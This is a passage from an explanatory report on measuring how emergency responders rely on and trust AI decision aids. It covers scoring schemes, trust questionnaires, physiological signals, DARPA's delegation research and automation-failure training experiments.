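| Right advice rejected | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Correct decisions | 75% | 80% | 50% |
| Total harm | 50 | 13 | 10 |

Crew C makes the fewest correct decisions but does the least harm. With these weights, a crew should reject the advice whenever the chance that it is wrong is above one in 11, or about 9%. With equal weights, the crew should reject it only when that chance is above 50%.

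The ranking depends on the weights. If a delay were only five times as harmful, crew B would do less harm than crew C (8 versus 10). Designers should therefore agree on the weights with clinicians before seeing any results. Fixed weights also stop making sense when ambulances run out, because the tenth stable patient sent early may delay someone who is bleeding.

A crew that rejected all of the tool's advice would have a total harm of 15, barely worse than crew B's, so a tool this unreliable improves even a good crew's decisions only slightly.

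Schoeffer and colleagues suggest using F-scores, which engineers use to evaluate machine-learning models. The standard version, F1, combines the share of followed advice that was right with the share of right advice that people followed. Crews A and B have the same F1 score, 0.86, because F1 does not directly count rejections of wrong advice. F0.5 penalises following wrong advice more heavily, and crew B scores 0.90 on it, compared with 0.79 for crew A.

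Peh and colleagues propose that a serious failure should cap the whole score instead of subtracting points from it. Under this rule, a dispatcher who sent a dying patient to a nurse line could not make up for it with good decisions on easy calls. A cap is easier to explain to staff than a table of weights, but it makes the score depend heavily on one call.

### Disputes over what counts as appropriate

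Researchers also disagree about which behaviour to call appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis found three approaches, and researchers using different ones can label the same sequence of answers differently.

| First answer, advice, final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
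| Right, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

Ten of the 22 studies used the traditional approach, which compares only the advice and the final decision. Another ten used Schemmer and colleagues' appropriateness approach, which counts only disagreements. The other two used the dominance approach, which assesses whether the technology's influence helped or harmed the decision. A figure for "over-reliance" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the researchers counted it.

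Schoeffer and colleagues define over-reliance across a set of decisions as following the tool more often than it is right. The Swedish dispatchers over-relied by that definition, although they would have chosen correctly more often if they had followed every recommendation. Because the definition describes only the amount of reliance, a training officer can't use it to decide whether dispatchers should follow the tool more or less often.

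Schoeffer and colleagues therefore add a separate quality score, which measures where a crew's accuracy falls between the worst and best possible at its level of compliance. Crew B was correct 80% of the time, in a possible range of 40% to 90%, so its quality is (80 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.8. Crew A has no quality score, because a crew that follows every recommendation can get only one result.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object to judging reliance by whether each piece of advice turned out to be right. If a tool is right 90% of the time and a dispatcher has no evidence against its advice on a particular call, following it is sensible even if the advice proves wrong. Conventional scoring would count that call as over-reliance.

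Their alternative compares people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the tool and the person are to be right in each case. It then splits the shortfall into reliance loss, which comes from following the tool too often or too seldom, and discrimination loss, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

For example, suppose a dispatcher and a tool disagree on ten calls, and the tool is right on six. The dispatcher follows the tool on six calls, but it is right on only three of those. The dispatcher is therefore correct on four calls, but would have been correct on six by always following the tool. If the calls contained enough clues to tell the cases apart, the whole shortfall is discrimination loss. Telling this dispatcher to trust the tool more or less would not address the problem, which is choosing when to follow it.

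Guo and colleagues found this pattern when they reanalysed an online experiment with law-school admission questions. Participants followed the AI too often, but that reduced their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. The main calculation used a generous ideal in which the right choice could be known from the details of each case, but a more cautious version led to the same conclusions.

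The method is hard to use in an emergency service. It needs people's own answers as well as the tool's, so it has the same problem with first answers as Schemmer and colleagues' ratios. It also needs enough cases to estimate how likely the people and the tool each are to be right. For a single exercise, the two rates below are easier to calculate and explain, provided participants could have discovered the planted errors.

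### Measuring checks

Designers cannot tell from decisions alone whether a person checked the advice or accepted it without checking and was lucky. They can also record the checks, in three main ways.

One way to measure checking is to record how much of the relevant information a person opened. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, had 23 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft with an automated diagnostic aid. They listed the readings needed to verify each diagnosis and recorded what share of them the students opened before acting. Those who later caught a wrong diagnosis had opened 89% of the relevant readings on earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who followed it.

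A perfect checking score does not guarantee a good decision. Of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 20% (only three or four people) had opened every reading needed to disprove it. They may have misread or failed to take in the values, or understood them and believed the aid anyway. An instructor can find out more by asking students afterwards what a reading showed.

The score also gives every reading equal weight. A paramedic checking an injury score might open three of the four relevant readings and get 75%, but miss the falling blood pressure that shows the injury score is wrong. Some checks, such as seeing that a patient is pale and sweating, leave no trace in the software, so an observer or a camera may have to record them.

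Another measure is how long a person takes to accept the advice after it appears. Very short times are the most informative. Nobody can read a 60-word patient summary in one second, so a paramedic who accepts it that fast has not checked it. Long times are ambiguous, because the paramedic may have been reading the summary, hesitating or doing another task, such as lifting a stretcher. Experts may also check faster than novices, so it helps to compare each person's time with their own times on similar cases.

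Neither measure covers reliance on a tool that gives no alert. Bahner and colleagues measured this by counting how many readings the students opened per minute in the two minutes before each fault, when the aid was showing no alert. In a dispatch exercise, the equivalent is how often dispatchers ask about breathing when no alert has appeared. Many protocols require that question anyway, so designers need a comparison with calls on which the software is switched off. If dispatchers ask on 95% of those calls but on only 80% of calls where the software is on and gives no alert, they are probably relying on the lack of an alert.

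A count of these checks can include questions that a dispatcher asks by rote, ignoring the answers. The count may also be higher than it would be on an ordinary shift, because people who expect planted errors are likely to be more watchful. More checking is not always better, because a dispatcher who asks every caller the same question four times will catch more errors but also delay more ambulances.

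### What one session can show about one person

Crew B followed one of five wrong recommendations, or 20%. Its true rate, meaning the share it would follow over many similar cases, could be very different. The exact binomial method gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1% to 72%. A crew with a true rate at the upper limit would follow at most one of five wrong recommendations about 2.5% of the time, and a crew at the lower limit would follow at least one about as rarely.

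Even if a dispatcher rejects all five wrong recommendations in an exercise, the 95% confidence interval for their rate of accepting wrong advice runs from 0% to 52%. One such exercise therefore cannot show that a person relies on the tool appropriately.

A dispatcher would have to face 36 wrong recommendations and reject every one to bring the upper limit below 10%. At the rate in the earlier dispatch example, five errors in 50 minutes, presenting that many would take six hours.

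Luck can also make a person seem to improve on the tool. Schoeffer and colleagues consider someone who makes ten yes-or-no decisions with a tool that is right on seven. If that person follows seven recommendations chosen at random and rejects the other three, they have an 18% chance of getting more decisions right than the tool.

More decisions help only if they cover different situations. Peh and colleagues cite research on practical tests showing that people's scores depend heavily on which tasks they get. A dispatcher may be good at spotting wrong advice about seizures but bad at spotting it when the caller speaks little English. Twenty versions of the seizure call would measure the first skill precisely but would not measure the second.

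The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard tool for deciding test length, can be used to estimate how many sessions are needed to score an individual reliably. If one session has a reliability of r, where 1 would mean a score free of random error, then k comparable sessions have a reliability of kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]. For example, if one session had a reliability of 0.4, it would take six to reach 0.8.

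A pass mark also has to be higher than the score a person can get without thinking. Peh and colleagues call this score the "AI floor" and recommend measuring it with the best of the lazy strategies. In the two-crew example the floor is 75%, so crew A would be certified if the pass mark were 70%. Also requiring a minimum score on the wrong recommendations would prevent that, but with only five wrong recommendations the result would still depend largely on chance.

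Estimates for a group are more precise than estimates for one person. If 20 dispatchers each face the same five wrong recommendations and follow 20 of the 100 in total, the same method gives an interval of about 13% to 29%. This interval is too narrow because the method assumes 100 independent decisions, but these come from only 20 people and five calls. One confusing recording could account for most of the mistakes. Designers can reduce this problem by giving different dispatchers different calls and by reporting results for each call as well as the total.

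Studies of experienced responders often have too few participants for reliable results, even at group level. Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, divided 12 retired Dutch police officers among four versions of a predictive-policing tool, an average of three per version. With groups that small, a failure to find an effect is weak evidence that there is none. Larger samples usually come from the general public, and Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they examined relied on novices. A service that wants to know how its own dispatchers rely on a tool will probably have to combine results from several sessions or centres.

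## Measuring trust from ratings, body signals and delegation choices

Asking people how much they trust a tool takes a minute and needs no answer key, whereas scoring their reliance on it takes dozens of decisions with known correct answers. Because trust is an attitude, asking is also the most direct way to measure it. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts the methods researchers use into self-reports, behaviour and physiological signals such as heart rate. Military researchers have recently emphasised one behaviour, whether a medic would hand a decision over to an AI. None of these methods measures calibrated trust unless researchers also know how well the tool performs.

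### Trust questionnaires

Jian and colleagues published a widely cited questionnaire, the Checklist for Trust between People and Automation, in 2000. People rate 12 statements about a system from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Five express distrust: the system is deceptive, behaves in an underhand way, arouses suspicion, makes the person wary or will do harm. The other seven concern confidence, security, integrity, dependability, reliability, trust and familiarity.

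To get a single score, researchers reverse the distrust answers, so that a 1 becomes a 7, and average all 12 answers. *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* tested the scale on descriptions of AI systems and found that the 12 answers were highly consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha of 0.94, where 1 is the maximum). But for an emergency tool, the checklist's wording makes it likely that even consistent answers measure the wrong thing.

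Suppose a dispatcher thinks the cardiac-arrest software is often wrong. The dispatcher gives 3 to each of the seven trust statements and 5 to being suspicious and wary, but 1 to the statements about deception, underhandedness and harm, because the software's errors are not attempts to trick anyone. The average is exactly 4, the midpoint of the scale, even though the dispatcher thinks the tool performs poorly. The statements about deceit hardly apply to the software, but low ratings on them count as trust and raise the score.

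Some people also tend to agree with whatever they read. A paramedic who gives 5 to all 12 statements scores 4.2, which looks like mild trust but means very little. If researchers score trust and distrust separately, this paramedic stands out as both trusting and distrustful. The distrust statements also come first on the form and may influence later answers, so shuffling the statements is sensible.

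Other questionnaires measure different grounds for trust separately. According to *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare*, they cover a system's ability, its reliability and its benevolence, meaning whether it serves the user's interests. An emergency manager might believe that evacuation software forecasts floods well but suspect that its vendor hides its failures. Averaging the two ratings would hide that suspicion. The ability ratings are more useful for calibration because they can be compared with an error rate, while there is no such figure for the vendor's integrity.

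A single question, such as "How much do you trust this tool?", is quick enough to repeat after every call, so it can show when trust changed. But it leaves respondents to decide what "trust" means. *Measuring trust* notes that even researchers have defined it as a belief, an attitude, an intention and a behaviour. Longer questionnaires don't remove this ambiguity, and in one study of team training, two of them gave conflicting results.

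Ratings also depend on the person giving them. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) gave 17 US Army aviators a short questionnaire about their general willingness to trust automation, and then the checklist after each of four simulator trials. Aviators who were more trusting in general also rated the specific system higher (p = .047). If one shift rates a tool higher than another, the reason may be who works on that shift, so it is safer to compare people's ratings with their own earlier ones.

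On average, trust ratings do respond to a tool's reliability, and researchers disagree less about this. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed experiments that varied the automation's reliability and found that greater reliability raised trust ratings twice as fast as it raised actual use. But a rating can reflect only the errors a person notices. Participants in Grace and colleagues' first-aid study rated their trust about equally whether or not they had controlled the bleeding.

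### Comparing a rating with the tool's reliability

A checklist score of 5 on a seven-point scale isn't enough to tell whether a dispatcher trusts a tool too much. The score may be too low if the tool is right 95% of the time, and is probably too high if the tool is right 40% of the time. Even when the tool's reliability is known, the trust score is in different units. An analyst can convert the 5 into 67% of the way from the bottom of the scale to the top, but that doesn't mean the dispatcher thinks 67% of alerts are correct.

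It is better to ask for an estimate in the same units as the reliability figure: "Of the next 20 alerts, how many will be correct?" The estimate minus the measured rate is a calibration error, which is positive for over-trust and negative for under-trust.

Dispatchers have to be asked about each type of call separately, because an overall estimate can hide larger errors. The invented cardiac-arrest tool's alerts are correct 90% of the time on clear lines and 30% on noisy ones, which averages 60% with equal numbers of each. A dispatcher who expects 16 of 20 alerts to be correct on clear lines and 14 of 20 on noisy ones estimates 75% overall, only 15 points too high. But that dispatcher underestimates the tool by 10 points on clear lines and overestimates it by 40 on noisy ones, where its alerts are most likely to be wrong.

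Outside scripted exercises, the tool's reliability is an estimate. If a centre follows up 20 alerts and finds that 12 were correct, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 36% to 81%, so a dispatcher who expects 75% of alerts to be correct could be perfectly calibrated.

### A testbed that computes the gap

Some researchers want software to track calibration while people work. *CRiDiT* (Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi, 2026) presents a chatbot that maintains two scores between 0 and 1, one for how trustworthy the AI is and one for how much the person trusts it. The trust gap is the person's trust score minus the AI's trustworthiness score. If the gap in either direction exceeds a threshold of between 0.06 and 0.08, depending on the task, the system classes the person as over-trusting or under-trusting and displays a warning.

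The machine score starts at 0.925, the language model's result on MMLU, a general knowledge test. An observer then raises or lowers it by recording events, such as a flaw deliberately added to an answer, and judging how serious each one is. The human score starts from a questionnaire. The participant then accepts or rejects each chatbot answer and rates four things, including how reliable and predictable the answer was. The decision to accept or reject counts for about 85% of each update to the human score, and the ratings count for the rest.

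Fifteen people took part, and the system logged 144 steps. They worked on hiring, financial or legal tasks, and none of the tasks involved an emergency. Some had at least two years' experience in the field, while others were doctoral students with none. One of the inexperienced participants in the legal task produced this record:

| Step | Event | Human score | Machine score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
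| 1 | Session starts | 0.658 | 0.925 | −0.267 |
| 3 | Observer adds a flaw | 0.658 | 0.730 | −0.072 |
| 4 | Participant's trust rises | 0.876 | 0.730 | +0.146 |
| 5 | Observer adds another flaw | 0.876 | 0.492 | +0.384 |
| 6 | Participant's trust falls | 0.650 | 0.492 | +0.158 |

Most of the gap between the human and machine scores at step 5, which looks like severe over-trust in the chatbot, comes from timing. The observer lowered the machine score before the participant saw the flawed answer, but the human score could change only after the participant had rated that answer.

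The starting values cause a similar problem. All 15 sessions began in under-trust, although participants said they were fairly willing to trust the chatbot (5.0 out of 7). The questionnaire gave starting scores between 0.540 and 0.746, below the 0.925 from MMLU, so this result was fixed before the conversations began. Answers about privacy concerns and risk aversion were also scored incorrectly. They were not reversed, so people with more of either got a higher trust score.

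In 16 of 25 cases where the observer made the chatbot worse, the human score did not change. Participants may have missed the flaws, or they may have noticed them and accepted the answer anyway, which would barely affect a score that depends mainly on acceptance. The human score also stayed the same in 21 of 26 steps where a warning to verify the output appeared on its own during over-trust.

Correcting the chatbot's answer narrowed the gap in all six cases of over-trust because of how the gap was calculated. The observer recorded each correction as evidence in the AI's favour, which raised the machine score, so the gap could close without the participant becoming any more careful. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe the testbed and not its users, and they want the next version to start from evidence about the task at hand.

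A dispatch centre that built something similar would also have to choose an initial estimate of the software's accuracy. Results from the centre's own calls would be a better basis than the vendor's national figure. That figure would be easy to use, but it could make a dispatcher seem under-trusting when they know that the software is less accurate with the local accent. Even with local results, an instructor could not tell from a single gap between the dispatcher's trust and the estimated accuracy which of the two was wrong.

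### Gaze, heart rate and skin conductance

Questionnaires interrupt the work or come after it, when people may misremember, while sensors record throughout. Eye trackers record where someone looks and for how long, heart monitors record the pulse and how it varies, and electrodes on the skin measure conductance, which rises with sweat.

Gaze is the most useful of these signals for an exercise because it can show that a responder missed a check. If a paramedic accepts an injury score without looking at the blood pressure on the same screen, they did not use that reading to verify the score. A long look at the reading is weaker evidence that they did use it, because a long look is as ambiguous as a long delay before accepting the advice.

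Heart rate and skin conductance show arousal, which rises with stress, mental effort and physical exertion. A review, *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, describes an association between lower skin conductance and greater trust in automation, but presents the lower conductance as a sign of less mental load and emotion. A dispatcher might be calm because the software is reassuring, the call is easy or the shift has been quiet. A firefighter who has just climbed four floors in heavy gear will have a high heart rate regardless of what the display shows.

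Ranes and colleagues recorded heart activity and eye movements but left them out of their analysis of trust because they judged that the available signals indicate stress. They also found that aviators who reported a heavier workload were more likely to switch on the automation when prompted. A researcher who saw a faster pulse together with more compliance could easily conclude that the pulse measured trust, even if people had accepted help because they were busy.

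A body signal is easier to interpret if the tool's reliability changes while the task stays the same. *Modeling trust and its dynamics from physiological signals and embedded measures* describes such a task, in which a simulated system searched satellite data for troops and was right 67% of the time in one condition and 84% in the other. Participants didn't know these figures, but they could ask to see the evidence behind a classification. If a body signal differed between the conditions, and the same people asked for evidence less often when the system was better, the signal would be more likely to be linked to trust, though it might still reflect the extra effort of dealing with errors.

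For most emergency services, sensors are better suited to explaining mistakes than to scoring trust. An incident commander who missed a wrong air-pressure reading may never have looked at it, or may have looked while overloaded. A commander who never looked needs a better habit of checking, while an overloaded one may need a simpler display or another person to watch it.

### Delegation in DARPA's In the Moment programme

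In an emergency, what matters is what people let the tool do, and ratings and body signals measure this only indirectly. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) made delegation the main measure in its In the Moment programme. In *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program*, the programme's manager, Turek (2024), defined trust for its purposes as a person's willingness to delegate difficult decisions to an algorithm. This definition is behavioural, unlike Lee and See's, and it concerns AI that would make the decision itself instead of advising.

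In announcing the programme, DARPA (2022) said that combat, medical triage and disaster relief often require choices with no single right answer, on which experienced leaders may disagree. The programme aims to measure how a trusted person makes such choices and build an AI that makes them in the same way. An "alignment score" measures how closely the AI's decisions match the person's.

Researchers first describe each person by a few decision attributes. McVay, de Visser and colleagues, in *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, used four:

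- Merit focus is how far someone gives priority to patients according to their moral responsibility for what happened.
- Affiliation focus is how far someone favours patients from their own military unit.
- Personal safety is how much weight someone gives to their own safety when triage is dangerous.
- Search or stay is whether someone tends to look for more casualties or keep treating the ones already found.

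Participants reveal these attributes by choosing between patients in a series of scenarios. The AI then gets a target for each attribute. The software company Kitware built a version in which language models score each option against the attributes and a separate statistical step turns the scores into a recommendation, according to its *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026). A "baseline" AI makes the same decisions without targets.

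*ALIGN* (2025) gives an example in which a target changed whom a language model treated first, while the model's medical knowledge stayed the same. Two people needed treatment, a thief and a person who had tried to stop the theft. Given a target of high "moral desert", an attribute similar to merit focus, the model chose to first treat the person who had tried to stop the theft, citing that person's greater moral merit.

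In an early test, reported in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*, Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) recruited 263 members of the public online, none with medical or triage training. Each chose between patients in four scenarios, then saw an artificial decision-maker make the same or the opposite choice in a closely matched case and rated their trust in it. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when its choice matched the participant's (p = .02). An explanation from the decision-maker made no statistically significant difference to trust ratings.

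McVay and colleagues then recruited 75 military medical staff from the Virginia Air National Guard and the Army's 25th Infantry Division. Fifty-two were combat medics, and most of the others were emergency medical technicians, nurses or physician assistants. The analysis covered 64 of the 75 recruits. After the attribute assessment, each participant saw decisions by an AI aligned with them, a baseline AI and a misaligned AI, and rated their trust in each.

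Participants tended to give higher trust ratings to AIs whose decisions more closely matched their own. The correlation was small but statistically significant both when the AIs were aligned on one attribute (.22, 189 ratings) and when they were aligned on several (.23, 256 ratings). If the scores followed a normal distribution, the better-aligned of two randomly chosen AIs would get the higher trust rating about 57% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

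Participants also had to choose which of two AIs they would rather delegate to, and they picked the aligned AI over the baseline in 85% of cases. This preference is much stronger than the correlations suggest, likely because people use rating scales differently. A generous medic might give the aligned AI 5 and the baseline 4, while a strict one might give them 3 and 2. Both prefer the aligned AI, but the generous medic rates the baseline higher than the strict medic rates the aligned AI, which weakens the correlation.

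The 85% comes from a forced choice between two AIs, where even a medic who would rather keep every decision had to pick one. It therefore doesn't measure the share of decisions medics were willing to delegate. A third option, "I would decide myself", would show how much delegation they wanted. The figure is easy to confuse with a target that Kitware attributes to DARPA, which is to raise the share of human decisions delegated to AI from 60% in the first phase to 85%.

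In October 2025, British medics took part in related trials at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, published by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory in March 2026, describes how researchers measured the medics' attributes in desktop scenarios and then in virtual reality. These attributes included merit, affiliation and the weight a medic gives to how long a patient might live and how good that life might be. Participants then reviewed a supposed lead medic's decisions and chose whether they would delegate to that person. The researchers revealed only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI, either aligned or misaligned with the participant.

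Hiding the AI separates the effect of shared priorities from medics' opinions of machines, but it also limits the conclusions. A medic who would delegate to a like-minded colleague may refuse to delegate to software that makes identical decisions, for example because nobody can ask it to explain them. To test this, researchers would need to tell half the participants about the AI at the start. Dstl's account contains no numerical results.

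The American team also used virtual reality to test whether the attribute assessments predicted people's behaviour in a more realistic incident. McVay and colleagues report that the assessments predicted treatment order and evacuation decisions, among other things, but give no effect sizes. *Alignment in Decision-Making Attributes Predicts Trust and Delegation to AI Systems* (2025) reports the same general relationship for decisions on which experts disagree. The programme's second phase, which began in April 2025 according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, extends the work to cybersecurity and aims for delegation without a human in the loop.

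### Shared priorities and accurate advice

The evidence that people prefer an AI with similar priorities is fairly good, because the researchers chose which AIs each medic saw and the medics had relevant training. It fits the finding that Dutch police officers trusted advice more when it matched their own judgement. But this preference may not be a good guide to delegation, since an AI can share a medic's values and still misread a patient's blood pressure.

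The programme's response is that it deals with choices that have no agreed right answer. If experts disagree about which of two patients with comparable injuries to treat first, there is no error rate to calibrate trust against. It then seems reasonable for a medic to prefer an AI that would choose as they would. The same could apply to an incident commander, whose willingness to risk a crew for a slim chance of a rescue is partly a matter of values.

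That answer works for the scenarios but less well for a whole incident, which involves questions of value and fact at the same time. Suppose a medic faces 100 triage decisions. Eighty depend on facts, such as which patient is bleeding internally, and 20 depend on values.

| | Aligned AI | Baseline AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on the 80 factual decisions | 75% (60) | 90% (72) |
| Matches the medic on the 20 value decisions | 90% (18) | 50% (10) |
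| Decisions the medic would endorse, knowing all the facts | 78 | 82 |

In this invented case, the medic would do better with the baseline AI, but an exercise made up only of value decisions would lead the medic to prefer the aligned one. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues more generally that rational delegation has to weigh an AI's values against its accuracy and the range of actions open to it. Trusting an AI with every kind of problem would require near-perfect alignment and complete confidence in its knowledge.

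Some of the attributes may also be wrong for an AI to copy. The First Geneva Convention allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order in which wounded soldiers are treated. A medic with a strong affiliation focus may well trust an AI that puts the medic's own unit first, but neither the medic nor the AI should prioritize patients that way. A civilian ambulance service would have a similar problem with an AI that ranked an injured attacker last for treatment. Experts may disagree about such cases in practice even when their rules dictate the choice.

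Most tools in civilian emergency work deal mainly with questions that have correct answers. Whether a patient is in cardiac arrest or a flooded bridge is impassable doesn't depend on the responder's values. An exercise for these tools has to include wrong advice, and similarity scores cannot replace it. The In the Moment method would be more useful for identifying which disagreements with a tool are about values, so that instructors don't mark them as errors.

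### How well ratings predict behaviour

Trust ratings don't reliably show how much people rely on a tool. Patton and Wickens reviewed studies that had recorded both trust and reliance. On average, the correlation across people was quite low, so those who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more.

The aviators are a good test because they were professionals doing a demanding task, though not an emergency one. In each five-minute trial they managed four jobs at once, including tracking a target and balancing resources, and could hand any of them to automation. The type of job and the workload predicted how long they left the automation on, how often they switched it on unprompted and whether they switched it on after a prompt, but checklist scores did not. They delegated tracking and resource management far more often than communications.

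The aviators also used the automation about equally whether it was 70% or 90% reliable, though five minutes may have been too short for them to notice the difference. With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship between trust and use, since a simple correlation in a sample that small has to reach about .48 to be statistically significant. But the results make it unlikely that the relationship is strong enough for a commander to predict an aviator's behaviour from a trust questionnaire.

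King's *Interoperability for Human-AI Teaming and Decision-Making in Extreme Contexts* found a somewhat stronger link. Among 87 survey respondents who read emergency scenarios, those with more trust in AI chose its suggestion outright more often (a correlation of .32). This is a student's poster about hypothetical choices, and the respondents were not identified as emergency responders, so it deserves much less weight than Patton and Wickens' review.

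Ratings may predict behaviour better when they concern one specific piece of advice rather than the software in general, but no study here compared the two directly. Among the Dutch officers, who rated individual recommendations, an extra point of trust would raise a 50% chance of following one to 56%, a small change.

Workload and the effort of checking also affect behaviour, so a bad questionnaire is not the only possible cause of a weak correlation. A dispatch centre can therefore learn more from ratings and decisions together than from either alone. Suppose two dispatchers both accept nearly every alert on noisy lines without asking again. If one expects 90% of those alerts to be correct, the instructor can start by showing that the real figure is 30%. If the other already expects 30%, the instructor should instead find out what stops that dispatcher from asking.

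## Practising with a tool that makes mistakes

An instructor can warn dispatchers in a minute that their cardiac-arrest software sometimes misses an arrest, but it takes much longer to let each of them miss one in a simulated call and then hear what the caller would have said if asked. The case for taking that time rests mainly on experiments at the Berlin Institute of Technology, where engineering students looked after a simulated spacecraft using an automated aid. Some students experienced the aid's failures during practice, while others were only warned that it could fail.

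### The simulated spacecraft

The simulation, AutoCAMS, represents a life-support system that keeps oxygen, cabin pressure, temperature and other conditions within safe limits. It runs by itself until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An alarm then comes on, and the aid gives a diagnosis and recommends a repair. The student can accept the diagnosis or check it first by clicking to view tank levels, flow rates and graphs, each of which stays visible for ten seconds. A correct repair takes a minute. If the repair is wrong, the fault continues, so the student soon discovers the mistake.

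Students also had to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon whenever it appeared. Checking the aid therefore competed with other work, as it does for a dispatcher typing an address while the caller talks. Before using the aid, students spent about four hours learning to find faults without it, so they had the skill to recognise a wrong diagnosis.

A warning alone does not always stop people from following a tool's mistakes. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, told 42 students that a diagnostic aid was highly but not perfectly reliable and that they should check its diagnoses. The aid diagnosed 18 faults correctly and got the next one wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Of another 14 students who worked without the aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. All 42 students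 with the aid were warned, so we cannot tell from this experiment how many more would have followed the wrong diagnosis without the warning.

*Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026) concludes that warnings do make people less likely to take on an AI's bias. In one of its experiments, a classification task with about 200 people, 93% of those who were warned later said they had noticed errors by the AI, compared with 81.6% of the rest (p = .016). However, remembering that an AI made errors is easier than catching one in time, and the two groups' estimates of how often the AI was wrong (24.4% with the warning and 20.5% without) did not differ significantly.

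### Wrong diagnoses and missed alarms

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) trained 24 participants to use a diagnostic aid. Some saw it make wrong diagnoses during training, while the others were only warned that it might fail. Those who had seen the errors later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly.

It is less clear that this training reduced commission errors. Manzey and colleagues report that five participants (about 21%) followed a wrong diagnosis in the test, and that these five had generally checked less than the others. If the two groups were the same size, the difference between them would have been statistically significant only with all five in the same group.

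In a 2006 paper on the same kind of training, the same three researchers had found that students whose training included wrong diagnoses did not check the readings more often while the aid was reporting no fault. The students had learned to doubt its diagnoses but still relied on it to alert them to faults.

Bahner and colleagues then tried the opposite training on the 23 students for whom they recorded each reading checked. For one group, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten training faults, though all its diagnoses were correct. For the other group, the aid worked perfectly and the students received only a warning. A missing alarm is easy to overlook, so students listed the faults they found, and the experimenter reviewed the list with them after every 20 minutes of practice.

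The test lasted 100 minutes. The aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth, handled two more, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

| | Missed alarms in training | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute while the aid reported no fault | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Omission error at the first missed alarm | 18.2% | 80% |
| Omission error at the second missed alarm | 18.2% | 22.2% |

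The difference at the first missed alarm is large but comes from very few people. The percentages fit two of 11 students in the first group and eight of ten in the warned group. At the second missed alarm, they fit two of 11 and two of nine, so the warned group's figures seem to leave out some of its members. The students who caught the first missed alarm had not opened more readings beforehand than those who didn't, so extra checking may not fully explain the result.

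The gap had disappeared by the second missed alarm because the warned students had by then experienced a failure too. They learned about as much from that one failure in the test as the other students had learned from two in training. An exercise can therefore let responders first experience a tool's failure with a simulated patient instead of a real one.

Practice with missed alarms did not make students less likely to follow the wrong diagnosis at the end. About 74% followed it, whichever training they had received. Both groups had opened about 60% of the relevant readings on earlier faults.

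### A single early failure

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, tested wrong diagnoses again with 88 students, all of whom heard the warning. For half of them, the aid also misdiagnosed the first fault of the session. It then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses in a row before a final wrong one.

| Students who followed the final wrong diagnosis | No earlier failure | Earlier failure |
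|---|---|---|
| After 5 correct diagnoses | 6 of 22 (27.3%) | 0 of 22 (0%) |
| After 20 correct diagnoses | 3 of 22 (13.6%) | 2 of 22 (9.1%) |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The difference in the totals is statistically significant by the researchers' test (p < .03). An exact test, which suits small counts better, gives a p-value of about .05. If one more student with an earlier failure had followed the wrong diagnosis, the difference would not have been significant on either test.

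Students in the two longer groups also rated their trust in the aid every half hour. Without an early failure, trust rose at first, then fell sharply after the final wrong diagnosis to slightly below where it had started. With an early failure, trust fell immediately and was still low half an hour later, although the aid had been right five times since. It took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the one mistake, and trust never reached the level of the group that had seen no early failure. The second failure lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

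Students who experienced an early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% for the others, and they kept this up for the whole two hours even as their trust recovered. If responders behave the same way, a questionnaire could show that their trust was back to normal while they were still checking more often.

### Looking at a reading without taking it in

Eleven students followed the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had opened every reading that contradicted it. When the researchers stopped the simulation at that moment and asked about the readings, four of the five could not report them correctly. Three said the nitrogen flow had been normal, which fitted the aid's diagnosis, but it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and that student could give no clear reason for following it anyway.

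The same thing happened in the experiment where 18 students followed a wrong diagnosis after a warning. Eleven of them had opened every reading they needed to check it. Students who caught the error spent longer on readings that didn't fit the diagnosis, but those who missed it did not. Manzey and colleagues think the students who missed it kept clicking as instructed but had stopped paying attention to what they saw.

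To discourage dispatchers from asking about breathing by rote, an exercise can make them type the answer, such as "gasps every ten seconds", instead of ticking a box marked "breathing checked". An instructor can also pause an occasional call to ask what the caller just said. The Berlin experiments included neither remedy, and typing takes time that may not be available during a cardiac arrest call, so a centre would have to test both.

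### Practising each kind of error

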